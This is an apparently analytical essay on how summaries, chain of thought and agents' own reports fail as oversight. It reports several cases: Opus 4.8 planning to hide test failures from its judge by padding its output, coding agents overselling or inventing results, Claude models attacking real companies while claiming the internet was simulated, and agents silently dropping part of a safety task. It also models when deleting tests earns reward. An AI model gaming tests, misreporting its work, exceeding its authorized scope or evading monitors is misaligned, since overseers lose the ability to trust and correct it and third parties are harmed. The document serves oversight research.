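An agent may also try to control what its judge sees. During internal use, software showed an AI judge the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript, and the judge told Opus 4.8 to keep going if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 read the script behind these messages and concluded that the judge was wrong. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the judge's view. Anthropic's monitoring caught this, perhaps because the model had written out its plan. This tactic would be less likely to work if the judge saw a summary of the entire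 transcript, though enough padding could still cause the summary to omit the important part.

Anthropic also asks a model to check the system card, which is one more summary in the chain. For Opus 5, it had Claude Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft with internal discussions. The review found that the draft left out evidence that Opus 5 could pass on claims from sub-agents without verifying them, and Anthropic revised the draft in response. The same weakness would be a serious problem in a model that summarizes other models' summaries. This kind of check can find evidence that researchers discussed but the draft omitted. It would miss a behavior that a summary had hidden from the researchers, because neither the draft nor the discussions would mention it.

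Monitoring quality also affects how much risk Anthropic believes it is taking. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists internal monitoring among its safeguards against sabotage by its models, a risk it rates as "very low but not negligible". After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations that earlier reviews had missed, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" in a later system card.

For some behaviors, researchers can measure what the summaries miss with little effort. A program can search the raw training transcripts for signs of a network bypass, such as connections to outside addresses, and researchers can then check how many summaries of the flagged transcripts mention one. The search would not catch every bypass, but its mistakes would be largely independent of the summarizer's. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, which suggests that this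 is feasible even for very large collections.

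## When overseers relied on the agent's own account

In Anthropic's monitoring system, a separate model summarizes what the agent did. Many overseers instead rely on the agent's own final report or chain of thought. In 2026 this misled people or monitors in several settings. Coding agents gave users overly favorable reports. Claude models attacked real companies during security tests and described the targets as part of the exercise. A group of research agents dropped part of their task while staff followed their scores.

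### Coding agents that oversell their work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 paper by the AI research lab Transluce, measures how often coding agents make their work look better than it is. It examines about 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

Transluce counts an agent as overselling when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is materially better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the transcript supports. The overselling doesn't have to be intentional, but an accurate report must have been easy to give, for example because the agent had seen an error message or had noted in its reasoning that it couldn't check something.

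The definition covers both omissions and false statements. If the agent in the refund example reported only that every test passed, it would be overselling by omission, because it had deleted a test after seeing it fail. If it reported test results without running any tests, it would be making a false statement.

An agent can also falsely say it checked its work when the work is fine. In one session, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working", although it couldn't see the page because it was behind a login. The agent had written the link and the new version of the site was live, so the link was probably there. Transluce counts this as a mild, borderline case of overselling.

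In another, much worse case, a user had started a planning process in which the agent would ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and the transcript shows that it returned sixteen empty replies. Each time, the agent made up a specific answer, and it then saved the answers as the user's decisions. The user, who had never received any questions, was confused and asked where the answers had come from.

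Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts. For each one, it had to list the agent's claims, look for evidence of each claim in the record, and decide whether the agent had oversold its work. It also decided whether the case was severe, meaning that it was flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
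|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The 34.7% figure is the share of sessions with at least one oversold claim, including claims the agent corrected a few messages later. Longer sessions give an agent more chances to make such a claim, so the figure doesn't show what share of agents' reports are misleading. Transluce measured what the agents wrote, not how many users believed it. The large gap between the two collections could come from differences in users, tasks or models.

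Claude Fable drafted the judge's instructions from a description of the behavior and some annotated transcripts, and Transluce's researchers rewrote them where necessary. To check the judge, they tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases it called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of their own. After several rounds of changes, they had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, make the best case against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

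These steps should reduce false alarms among severe cases, but Transluce gives no figure for the judge's accuracy. Even a low error rate matters because severe cases are rare. The 1.8% corresponds to about 86 sessions, and if the judge wrongly labeled just 1% of the other sessions severe, more than half of those 86 would be false alarms. At the final rates, a random sample of 100 sessions would contain only about one case of severe overselling, so it would be of little use for measuring such errors.

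The judge probably also missed some omissions. Transluce found these harder to detect than active misbehavior, because a judge has to check the entire transcript. For example, if an agent reports only that the code is ready to merge, the judge has to notice that the user required a review and then confirm that none took place. Transluce decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. The transcripts also don't include the full codebase, so the judge couldn't always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

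The rates vary between models, from 62% of sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 17% with Claude Opus 4.7. Transluce warns against comparing them. People use different models for different work, so the sessions differ in more than the model. For example, if users mostly gave Haiku small jobs in projects without tests, it would have had more chances to say untested code worked. A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks. The two figures also come from only 37 and 46 sessions. Opus 4.6 accounts for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions, so the overall rate mostly describes that one model.

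### Claude's claim that the internet was simulated

In some of Transluce's severe cases, the agent acknowledges a problem in its chain of thought but leaves it out of its message to the user. The chain of thought can also mislead, as Anthropic found when it investigated four incidents in its security tests.

In each test, a Claude model had to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. An unreleased research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 each broke into an unrelated third party's system.

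Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents on July 30 and described them as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude regularly called the internet simulated in its chain of thought.

Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company acknowledges that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and says it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The July explanation fit Opus 4.7 especially poorly, since that model had written that its target was a real website.

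To test for bias, Anthropic showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to separate copies of the model, one at a time. The copies labeled 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real only about 1% of the time.

Part of this gap may be reasonable. The copies didn't have the earlier context, which said explicitly that there was no internet access, and someone who has been told this should need more evidence to conclude otherwise. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, while Mythos 5 had no such prompt. Still, Mythos 5 often treated signs of a real system as evidence of an unusually elaborate simulation, and with that reasoning almost nothing could have changed its conclusion.

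### Editing the evidence and running the model again

Anthropic tested more directly whether the stated belief explains the action. If an agent goes ahead because it thinks its target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it less likely to do so. Anthropic added such evidence to the transcripts, then reran the models from that point many times.

At one of these points, Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. In about 11% of reruns with the original evidence, it wrote that the target might be real. When the researchers added signs of a real system, such as certificate details, that share rose to about 88%. But the model took actions outside its test environment about as often as before.

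| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Outright statement that the system was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
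| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Mythos 5 stopped using the original route only when a line in the transcript stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns. Its view of its surroundings evidently affected its actions somewhat, but it kept going as long as there was room for doubt. The model went ahead just as often after writing that the target might be real, so "it thought this was a simulation" is a poor explanation, although the experiment doesn't establish that the model secretly knew the truth.

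The model's own recent activity seems to have mattered more. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since.

The same method gave more support to Opus 4.7's account of itself. This model had written that its target was real and had assumed that the exercise included it. As expected, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate from 69% to 23%. Most of the remaining actions only involved reading pages or data. The model's assumption that it had permission therefore seems to have influenced its actions, though it had no good basis for it. When the researchers asked who had authorized the attack and whether that authorization covered a real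 company's systems, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no such permission.

Reruns can also show that a true account is too reassuring. The research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name, and a summary could accurately report this. But when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further ten actions, the chance that it had stopped would reach 50% only after about 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued much longer.

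Each rerun began from a transcript that already contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it. A Claude model simulated the outside systems in the longer reruns, and AI graders classified the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in the differences between conditions than in the exact percentages. Using tools that interpret the model's internal activity, it also found weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but these tools can produce false explanations.

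### A monitor that accepted the explanation

Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. One monitor reads an agent's actions and chain of thought after the fact, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated and the activity therefore allowed. When the researchers removed only the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

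The monitor received the same actions and tool results in both conditions, and adding the agent's explanation made its verdict worse, so omission can't explain this failure. Anthropic's researchers made much the same mistake in July when they took the chain of thought as good evidence of what the model believed. In Setia and colleagues' small experiment, a false assurance that work was authorized seemed to have a similar effect on an AI judge, but the result could easily have been chance. The change from 1% to 50% is much larger, though it comes from a single incident.

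The chain of thought concealed one incident, but hiding it from every monitor would be a mistake because it exposed another. The same monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. The actions and tool results alone didn't raise an alarm, perhaps because they didn't make the harm clear.

A team could run the monitor twice, with and without the chain of thought, and treat a run as flagged if either version flags it. Judging by Anthropic's results, this would have caught all three incidents, since the version with the reasoning also flagged Opus 4.7. Running both would take more computing and produce more false alarms, though three incidents are too few to estimate how many more.

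Other monitors would have done better on Mythos 5. Anthropic's new blocking monitors, which can stop a run in progress, reliably caught the behavior in all three incidents. The classifiers that prevent customers from using Claude for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, and the classifier that checks actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked two.

These results are less reassuring than they sound. Anthropic built the blocking monitors recently to detect attempts to escape a test environment, and in every incident a model had left its test environment. The cyberattack classifiers flagged the instructions, before the models had done anything wrong. They would have stopped a legitimate exercise too, so their flags don't help an overseer identify which exercise has gone wrong. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off during security tests because they flag so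 much.

Test results can also make a monitor that trusts the agent's explanations look better than it is. Anthropic later recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, where the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, it had correctly stated that at least part of the setting was fake. A monitor that accepts such statements would rarely be wrong about runs like these, because nobody outside the simulation could be harmed. But it would fail in the rare case where the statement is false and real people are affected. Developers should therefore test monitors on transcripts in which the agent gives a plausible but false explanation.

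Mythos 5's chain of thought also calls for caution because training could have encouraged reasoning that looks good to a grader. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report on risks from its models, the reward calculation accidentally had access to the chain of thought in 2.7% of the model's training episodes. Anthropic looked for the source of the model's biased reasoning and didn't find a single root cause.

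### What the first transcript scan missed

To find these runs for its July disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly, it relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look. The search found the first three incidents.

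The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. They included the fourth incident, in which the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a third party in January. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work.

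The July disclosure was itself a summary of Anthropic's tests, and it left out an entire incident.

This discovery led to the much wider scan of 481 million transcripts, which included training runs, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to security. The first pass searched for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

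Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents before it ran the scan, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

What the agent wrote about a simulation doesn't affect a search for internet addresses. But if Claude also read the agents' reasoning during its review, a false explanation might have persuaded Claude as it did the monitor. Anthropic could check this by having Claude review a sample of the flagged transcripts again without the chain of thought and seeing whether any verdicts change.

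### Three days of normal scores

The August 2026 Risk Report also describes an omission with no known false statement to the overseers. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a yage.ai article about the report, gives the fullest account. For safety research in a controlled setting, Anthropic had asked several Claude agents to search for training data that looks harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted datasets to an automated scoring system. Researchers rarely interacted with the agents directly and mainly followed the scores, datasets and summaries.

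One agent wrote in its chain of thought that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and other agents followed its example. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the explanation in the notebook.

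Accurate scores could still mislead people, because a score measures how good a dataset is, not whether the technique behind it is new. Suppose the average score rises from 50 to 60 over three days. A researcher who sees only the average can't tell whether the agents tried ten new techniques and one worked well, or whether they refined an old one.

The article doesn't report that any agent lied to the researchers or tried to persuade them that the work was going well. However, one agent's note seems to have persuaded other agents to drop the same part of the task, although they might have decided to do so independently. Anthropic could test this by rerunning the later agents with the note removed from the notebook, much as it edited the evidence for Mythos 5.

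Anthropic finds the incident troubling because the agents withheld effort on safety research and at first no one noticed. Thezvi suspects that it was a failure of process, and perhaps of trust, more than of alignment. He points out that the requested work could also do harm, and questions whether Anthropic should want Claude to go along with it. But he agrees that silently doing less is a problem, and argues that agents therefore need to be free to refuse openly.

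The incident also bears on an argument in the Risk Report. According to the yage.ai article, Anthropic argues that agents could not hold back safety research very much without people noticing, because severe delays would be obvious and researchers remain skeptical of what models produce. The incident partly supports this, since someone noticed the slow progress within three days. But noticing it required an idea of how fast the work should go, and in new research perhaps nobody knows that. Slow progress also has many possible causes, and the notebook showed which one it was.

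A few changes would have made the problem easier to find. The agents' status reports could have included a section for declined parts of the task. Researchers could also have counted the new techniques in the logs each day, since the count should have dropped soon after the agents changed course. Reading the notebook daily would have been even simpler, and an AI monitor could have done it, because the agent had stated its decision plainly there.

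The notebook was useful partly because the agents wrote it for one another. If they expected overseers to read it, they might write less openly. Some evidence for this comes from Mythos 5, which acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect. Still, a team that starts monitoring such a notebook should keep checking it against the logs, because the notes may become less candid.

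## OpenAI's book summarizer, trained on ratings made from summaries

Developers can also use ratings made from summaries to train a model. OpenAI did this with raters who judged summaries of novels they hadn't read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model to summarize whole books, although GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

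The books were a test case for giving feedback on work that is too long to examine. A rater needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. Wu and colleagues estimate that raters could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the time needed for 100,000 pieces of feedback on small parts of books.

### A tree of summaries

A program split each book into passages, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined neighboring summaries and the model summarized the joined text, repeating this until a single summary covered the book. A typical book took four rounds of summarizing. Anthropic's later monitoring system uses the same idea with two rounds.

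| Level | What the model and the rater read | Summaries per book | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| Section | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| Higher levels | 2 to 8 summaries from the level below | A few | 384 tokens |

Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* reports that the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven totaling 692, and finally one of 116 words, about 1/220 the length of the play.

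Raters looked for coverage, accuracy and coherence and, mainly at the higher levels, for larger themes. They judged each summary only against its direct input, which was the book's text at the passage level and model-written text at every level above.

Wu and colleagues say they would ideally have let raters consult the book. They chose the simpler method because their models had short context windows and the alternative would have complicated the software and the raters' work.

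### Turning comparisons into a reward

People first wrote sample summaries, which the model learned to imitate. Raters then compared pairs of the model's own summaries and chose the better one. From these choices, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model, a second model that gives a score r(x, y) to a summary y of an input x. The scores predict how likely a rater is to prefer summary a to summary b:

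P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

If summary a scores 1.1 points higher than summary b, the predicted chance that a rater chooses a is 75%. The summarizer then wrote new summaries, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained by imitation.

Above the passage level, x is a sequence of summaries, so the formula doesn't include the book's own text. In the last phase of training, only about a third of the tasks were to summarize passages, although these make up about 90% of the tasks in a typical tree. Each summary received its own reward, and no reward passed from one level to another.

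### Following one omission up the tree

In an invented mystery novel, the gardener borrows the key to the study in chapter 2. This detail seems trivial until the last chapter, when it identifies him as the murderer.

The passage with the key is mostly about a quarrel at dinner. A rater compares a summary that covers only the quarrel with one that also has a sentence about the key. The rater prefers the first because the instructions say to penalize small details. This is a sensible choice, since the rater doesn't know how the book ends.

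At the next level, the model summarizes a dozen passage summaries, none of which mentions the key, so both candidate summaries of the section omit it too. The rater sees that one of them covers everything important in its input, and rewards it. The final summary may report the gardener's arrest without any clue leading up to it. A rater at the top might notice the gap, but couldn't tell whether the model dropped the clue or the novel never included one.

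Every rater in this example followed the instructions correctly, but together they rewarded faithful summaries of faulty inputs. A low score for the top-level summary wouldn't fix the problem, because it wouldn't apply to the passage summary that left out the key. Wu and colleagues recognize this weakness, and mention mystery novels and themes such as growing resentment, where each sign may be too small for a chapter summary to include.

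False statements can pass into higher-level summaries in the same way. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that it was a proposal of marriage. A rater at the next level would have to prefer a summary that repeats the proposal to one that correctly mentions a dance, because only the proposal is in the input.

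Small losses add up over several rounds. If each of the four rounds independently kept an important fact 90% of the time, only 66% of such facts would reach the final summary. Later rounds may also drop false details, since each round discards most of its input, but a missing fact can return only if the model already knows the book.

### Ratings by people who had read the book

Wu and colleagues tested the whole process on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed on which of two model-written summaries was better nearly 80% of the time.

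Raters gave a 6 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to just over 15%. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a 6 is similar to the average score for a human-written summary. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

Training on comparisons from raters who hadn't read the books seemed to help somewhat. At the largest model size, people who had read the books scored summaries from the model trained this way significantly higher than summaries from a model trained only to imitate people. The model trained on comparisons also had more training data, which may explain some of the gain.

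Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than those from any of the separate tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. A cleaner test would have two groups rate the same final summaries, one after reading the book and the other after reading only the summaries one level down. The difference in their scores would measure how much the second group missed.

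Some of the published summaries contain errors that a rater without the book would struggle to resolve. In a summary of the novel *In an Instant* that scored 2 out of 7, a character called Mo dies in a crash and then watches her mother at a wedding. In the human-written summary, the crash kills Mo's friend Finn, who watches over the survivors as a ghost. Someone who saw only the model's summaries could spot the contradiction but would have to guess which part was wrong. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed with one another less when the input summaries were less coherent, so errors in lower-level summaries also made the feedback on higher-level ones less reliable.

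Another summary, of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, never mentioned his presidency. Most raters would notice this without opening the book, because they already know who Obama is. They would have no such prior knowledge of an unfamiliar character in a novel.

The summaries also lacked coherence and often read like lists of events. More training at the top of the tree should have helped, but Wu and colleagues found this difficult. A model trained only on the opening section of each book, with its 10 to 13 passages and one section summary, did about as well as one trained on whole trees. The last model trained on whole trees was worse than the one before it. Confusing inputs and noisy ratings may be part of the reason, but Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the decline and couldn't rule out a bug.

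### How summarization has changed since

The 2021 scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent models with human writers. Readers rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 above the human writers on coherence, but all five models were still behind on informativeness and faithfulness.

Coherence is the only one of these qualities that a rater can judge without the source. A rater who sees only the summary would therefore notice that models now write more coherently than people, but would miss that they still leave out more and make more errors, so even a well-written summary needs checking.

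It's also unclear how much of the omission problem comes from building summaries in a tree. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read recent novels to check 130 model-written summaries of them. The readers criticized 65% of GPT-4's summaries for omissions when the model started from pieces of about 2,000 tokens. They criticized 81% of the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, which read up to 100,000 tokens at once and so needed far fewer rounds. Because the models differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, but reading longer pieces clearly didn't eliminate omissions.

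A summary can also be accurate but incomplete. The readers judged 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries to be faithful, but criticized 52% of the summaries for leaving out something important. Checking a summary claim by claim would miss most of these omissions.

One way to limit errors in a tree of summaries is to bring back some of the original text at each merge. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested several versions of this on novels and court documents. The version that most often scored best gave the model the lower-level summaries along with sentences taken directly from the source. It might have prevented the mistaken marriage proposal if the selected sentences had made the dance clear. But each round selects only from the sentences kept in the previous round, so a sentence about the gardener's key that was dropped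 in the first round could never return. The scores came from automatic measures rather than from people who had read the documents.

### Telling the summarizer what matters

The model summarized the dinner scene without any indication that someone would later need to know about the key. Systems that store summaries as an agent's memory have the same problem. In *From Lossy to Verified* (2026), a system that answered questions about long conversations using only stored summaries got 378 of 1,540 questions wrong. For 41% of those wrong answers, the summaries had left out the necessary information. For example, one summary recorded that one person had recommended a fantasy series to another, but didn't include the title.

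Wu and colleagues tried giving the summarizer the question in advance. For each of 100 questions about books and film scripts, they reran the whole tree, telling the model at every step to answer the question or pass on relevant information. They judged that the final summaries answered 29 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Many of the remaining questions appeared to belong to a different text, so the model's failures only partly explain the low totals. Rerunning the tree for every question took a lot of computation.

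This should be easier with agent runs, because a team can ask the same few questions about every run. If a model summarized step 212 of the refund agent's run without being given the user's instructions, it might treat the deleted test as cleanup. If it were told to report every change to the tests, the deletion would be much more likely to reach the final summary. Fixed questions cover only the misconduct the team thought to ask about.

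### From a fixed book to an agent in training

A novelist usually gives important events some space and tries to make them understandable. An agent's log doesn't emphasize important events, and the command that deletes a test may be one line among thousands. But a program can search a log for deleted files, which is far easier than searching a novel for signs of resentment.

Testing how well a process like this works is also much harder for long agent runs. Having two people read each of 40 books, at 12 hours a book, takes 960 hours. One person would need about 650 hours to read the 13-million-token paper-writing run, so 960 hours would cover only about one and a half readings of it.

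The most important difference is that training an agent using people's verdicts on summaries changes the agent's behavior, and therefore the record that the summarizer reads. Training in the book experiment changed only the summarizer. The novels stayed the same however people rated their summaries, and passage summaries were not rewarded for making the final summary look good.

If summaries usually leave out deleted tests, the refund agent would receive the same reward for deleting a failing test as for fixing the code. If deleting is easier, training could make it more common. Formal work on partial observation addresses this problem. The agent also writes much of its own log, so a comment such as "removed an obsolete test" could lead the summarizer to describe the deletion favorably, and training could then reinforce both the comment and the deletion. We can't estimate from the book experiment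 how quickly an agent would learn either habit, because the novels didn't change in response to the summarizer.

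## What a reward based on summaries teaches an agent

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze mathematically how an agent trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can earn more reward for worse work. Earlier theoretical work assumed that raters see everything that happens in a run. Lang and colleagues study what an agent learns when raters see only part of it.

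### Rewarding what the rater sees

In their model, each run t has a return G(t), which is its true value by the rater's own standards. The rater doesn't see the run itself, only an observation of it, such as the summary S(t). From the summary, the rater forms a belief about which runs could lie behind it. The observed return is the average return of those runs, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is:

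G_obs(t) = average of G(t′) over the runs t′ that could have produced S(t).

Suppose a good run is worth 1 and a bad run 0. A rater reads in the summary that every test passed and thinks there is a 90% chance the run was good. The observed return is then 0.9, whatever the agent did.

The gap between the two returns can go in either direction:

overestimation error: E⁺(t) = max(0, G_obs(t) − G(t))

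underestimation error: E⁻(t) = max(0, G(t) − G_obs(t))

The rater overestimates the run above by 0.9 if it was bad and underestimates it by 0.1 if it was good. These errors are like false acceptances and false alarms, except that they vary in size.

Training changes an agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions. The developer wants the policy with the highest average return, but Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF favors the policy with the highest average observed return. This happens because the reward model learns from raters' choices, which depend only on what the raters saw.

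### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The main theorem is that if RLHF favors a policy over the truly best one, the favored policy must have at least one of two faults compared with the best policy.

Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a fault in which the favored policy has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher average observed return than the best policy. The term doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

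The other fault is overjustification, where the favored policy has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average return. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in such detail that no time is left to discuss what to do next. Similarly, a coding agent might print pages of test results that the user doesn't want to read, so that no success goes unnoticed.

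The proof is short. For any run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so

E⁺(t) − E⁻(t) = G_obs(t) − G(t).

The same equation holds for averages over all of a policy's runs. Compared with the best policy, the favored policy has a higher average observed return but a lower average return, so its observed return minus its return is larger. Its overestimation minus its underestimation must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

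The theorem assumes that raters choose between runs according to a logistic formula like the one in the book experiment, that the reward model has unlimited comparisons, and that the training software treats raters as if they had seen everything. It also assumes that a given run always produces the same observation, but a model may summarize the same run differently each time. If the reward model scores the summary itself, we can meet this assumption by treating the finished summary as part of the run, so that each run has exactly one summary.

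A bigger limitation is that Lang and colleagues leave out cases where the AI tells people directly how its work turned out. Their example is a system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. An agent that writes a final report can also mislead a rater this way, by overselling its work.

### When deleting a test pays

This example compares two invented versions of the refund agent. The careful agent never changes the tests. It fixes the code in 80% of runs and leaves a failing test in the other 20%, and its summary always mentions the failure. The deleting agent gives up sooner. It fixes the code in 60% of runs and deletes the failing test in the other 40%, but its summaries mention only one in ten of these deletions. The rest of its summaries report only that every test passed. The rater believes the summaries, scoring a run 0 if its summary mentions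 a failure or deletion and 1 otherwise.

| Average per run | Careful agent | Deleting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Observed return | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 0.36 |
| Underestimation error | 0 | 0 |

The deleting agent does worse work and earns more reward, which is deceptive inflation. Making the rater more suspicious of all clean summaries doesn't help. If the rater scores them 0.7 instead of 1, the careful agent averages 0.56 and the deleting agent 0.67. The careful agent would earn more only if over half of the deletions appeared in the summary.

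Lang and colleagues show that the averages would be correct if the rater knew exactly which policy produced each run and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater would score a clean summary 1 when it came from the careful agent and 0.625 when it came from the deleting agent. They consider this assumption unrealistic. A rater who knew that much could estimate each policy's value without reading any summaries.

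Now suppose a third agent tries as hard as the careful one and deletes a test only when it would otherwise fail. Let m be the share of deletions that reach the summary, and k the penalty for a reported deletion. An honest failure scores 0 and a clean summary scores 1. Deleting the test then pays on average if

(1 − m) − mk > 0.

When a reported deletion scores the same as an honest failure (k = 0), deleting gives the agent a higher average score than failing honestly if any deletions go unreported. For deleting to score lower, the penalty has to be more than nine times the reward for a clean run if summaries report one in ten deletions. If they report half, a penalty slightly larger than the reward is enough.

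A suspicious rater can catch a hidden failure when it doesn't look like a success. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips. The agent can hide any error message. A successful installation always leaves a message in the log, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA means the agent either hid a failure or never tried.

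In one experimental setup, success is worth 11, an open failure −4, a hidden failure −5, and not trying 1. If the rater thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, the log is worth −2, which is better than an open failure. With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors has an observed return of 4.5 and a true return of 3, while open logging has 3.5 for both. Hiding errors no longer has the higher observed return once the rater is more than about 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. In simulations, the trained agent's behavior changed exactly where the theory predicted.

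### How vivid wording enters the reward

The rater in this model responds only to facts. The following extension adds the effect of wording. It is an original analysis and is not based on any experiment.

Let u be the quality of a run, as a rater would judge it from the facts in the summary. Let v be the vividness of the summary, counted as positive when vivid details make the run look good and negative when they make a fault stand out. The number β measures how much vividness sways the rater. The chance that the rater prefers run a to run b is then

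P(a preferred to b) = σ(u_a − u_b + β(v_a − v_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

If a summary's vividness is unrelated to the agent's behavior, it adds noise. For example, if run a is better than run b by 1.1, raters with equally vivid summaries choose run a 75% of the time. Suppose the wording randomly adds 1.1 to that difference or subtracts 1.1 from it. Raters then choose run a 90% of the time when the wording favors it and 50% when the wording favors run b, or 70% on average. A reward model would still learn that run a is better, but it would need about 75% more comparisons to be equally sure.

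The result is different if the summarizer always describes some behaviors more vividly than others. Suppose one agent deletes the partial-refund test and another loosens it so that a wrong refund passes. Both have a quality of −2. The summarizer writes that the first agent "wiped out" a test and the second "adjusted an expected value". If the vivid wording lowers raters' judgment of quality by 0.8 and the dull wording doesn't change it, raters prefer the loosened test 69% of the time. The reward model learns a value of −2.8 for deleting and −2 for loosening, and more comparisons make its estimate of this false difference more precise.

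An agent trained on this reward would learn to cheat in the way that sounds duller in a summary. It might also learn to avoid good behavior that sounds alarming, such as deleting an obsolete test when the user asks it to.

A bias that barely changes individual verdicts could still change an agent through training. In the pooled vividness experiments, a random reader of the vivid message had a more favorable attitude than a random reader of the non-vivid one about 59% of the time. If wording had the same effect on choices between runs, it would add about 0.36 inside the formula. Training often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each behavior by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the behavior's reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a bias of 0.36 multiplies the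 odds of the favored behavior by about 37, though real training may stop well before it reaches that policy.

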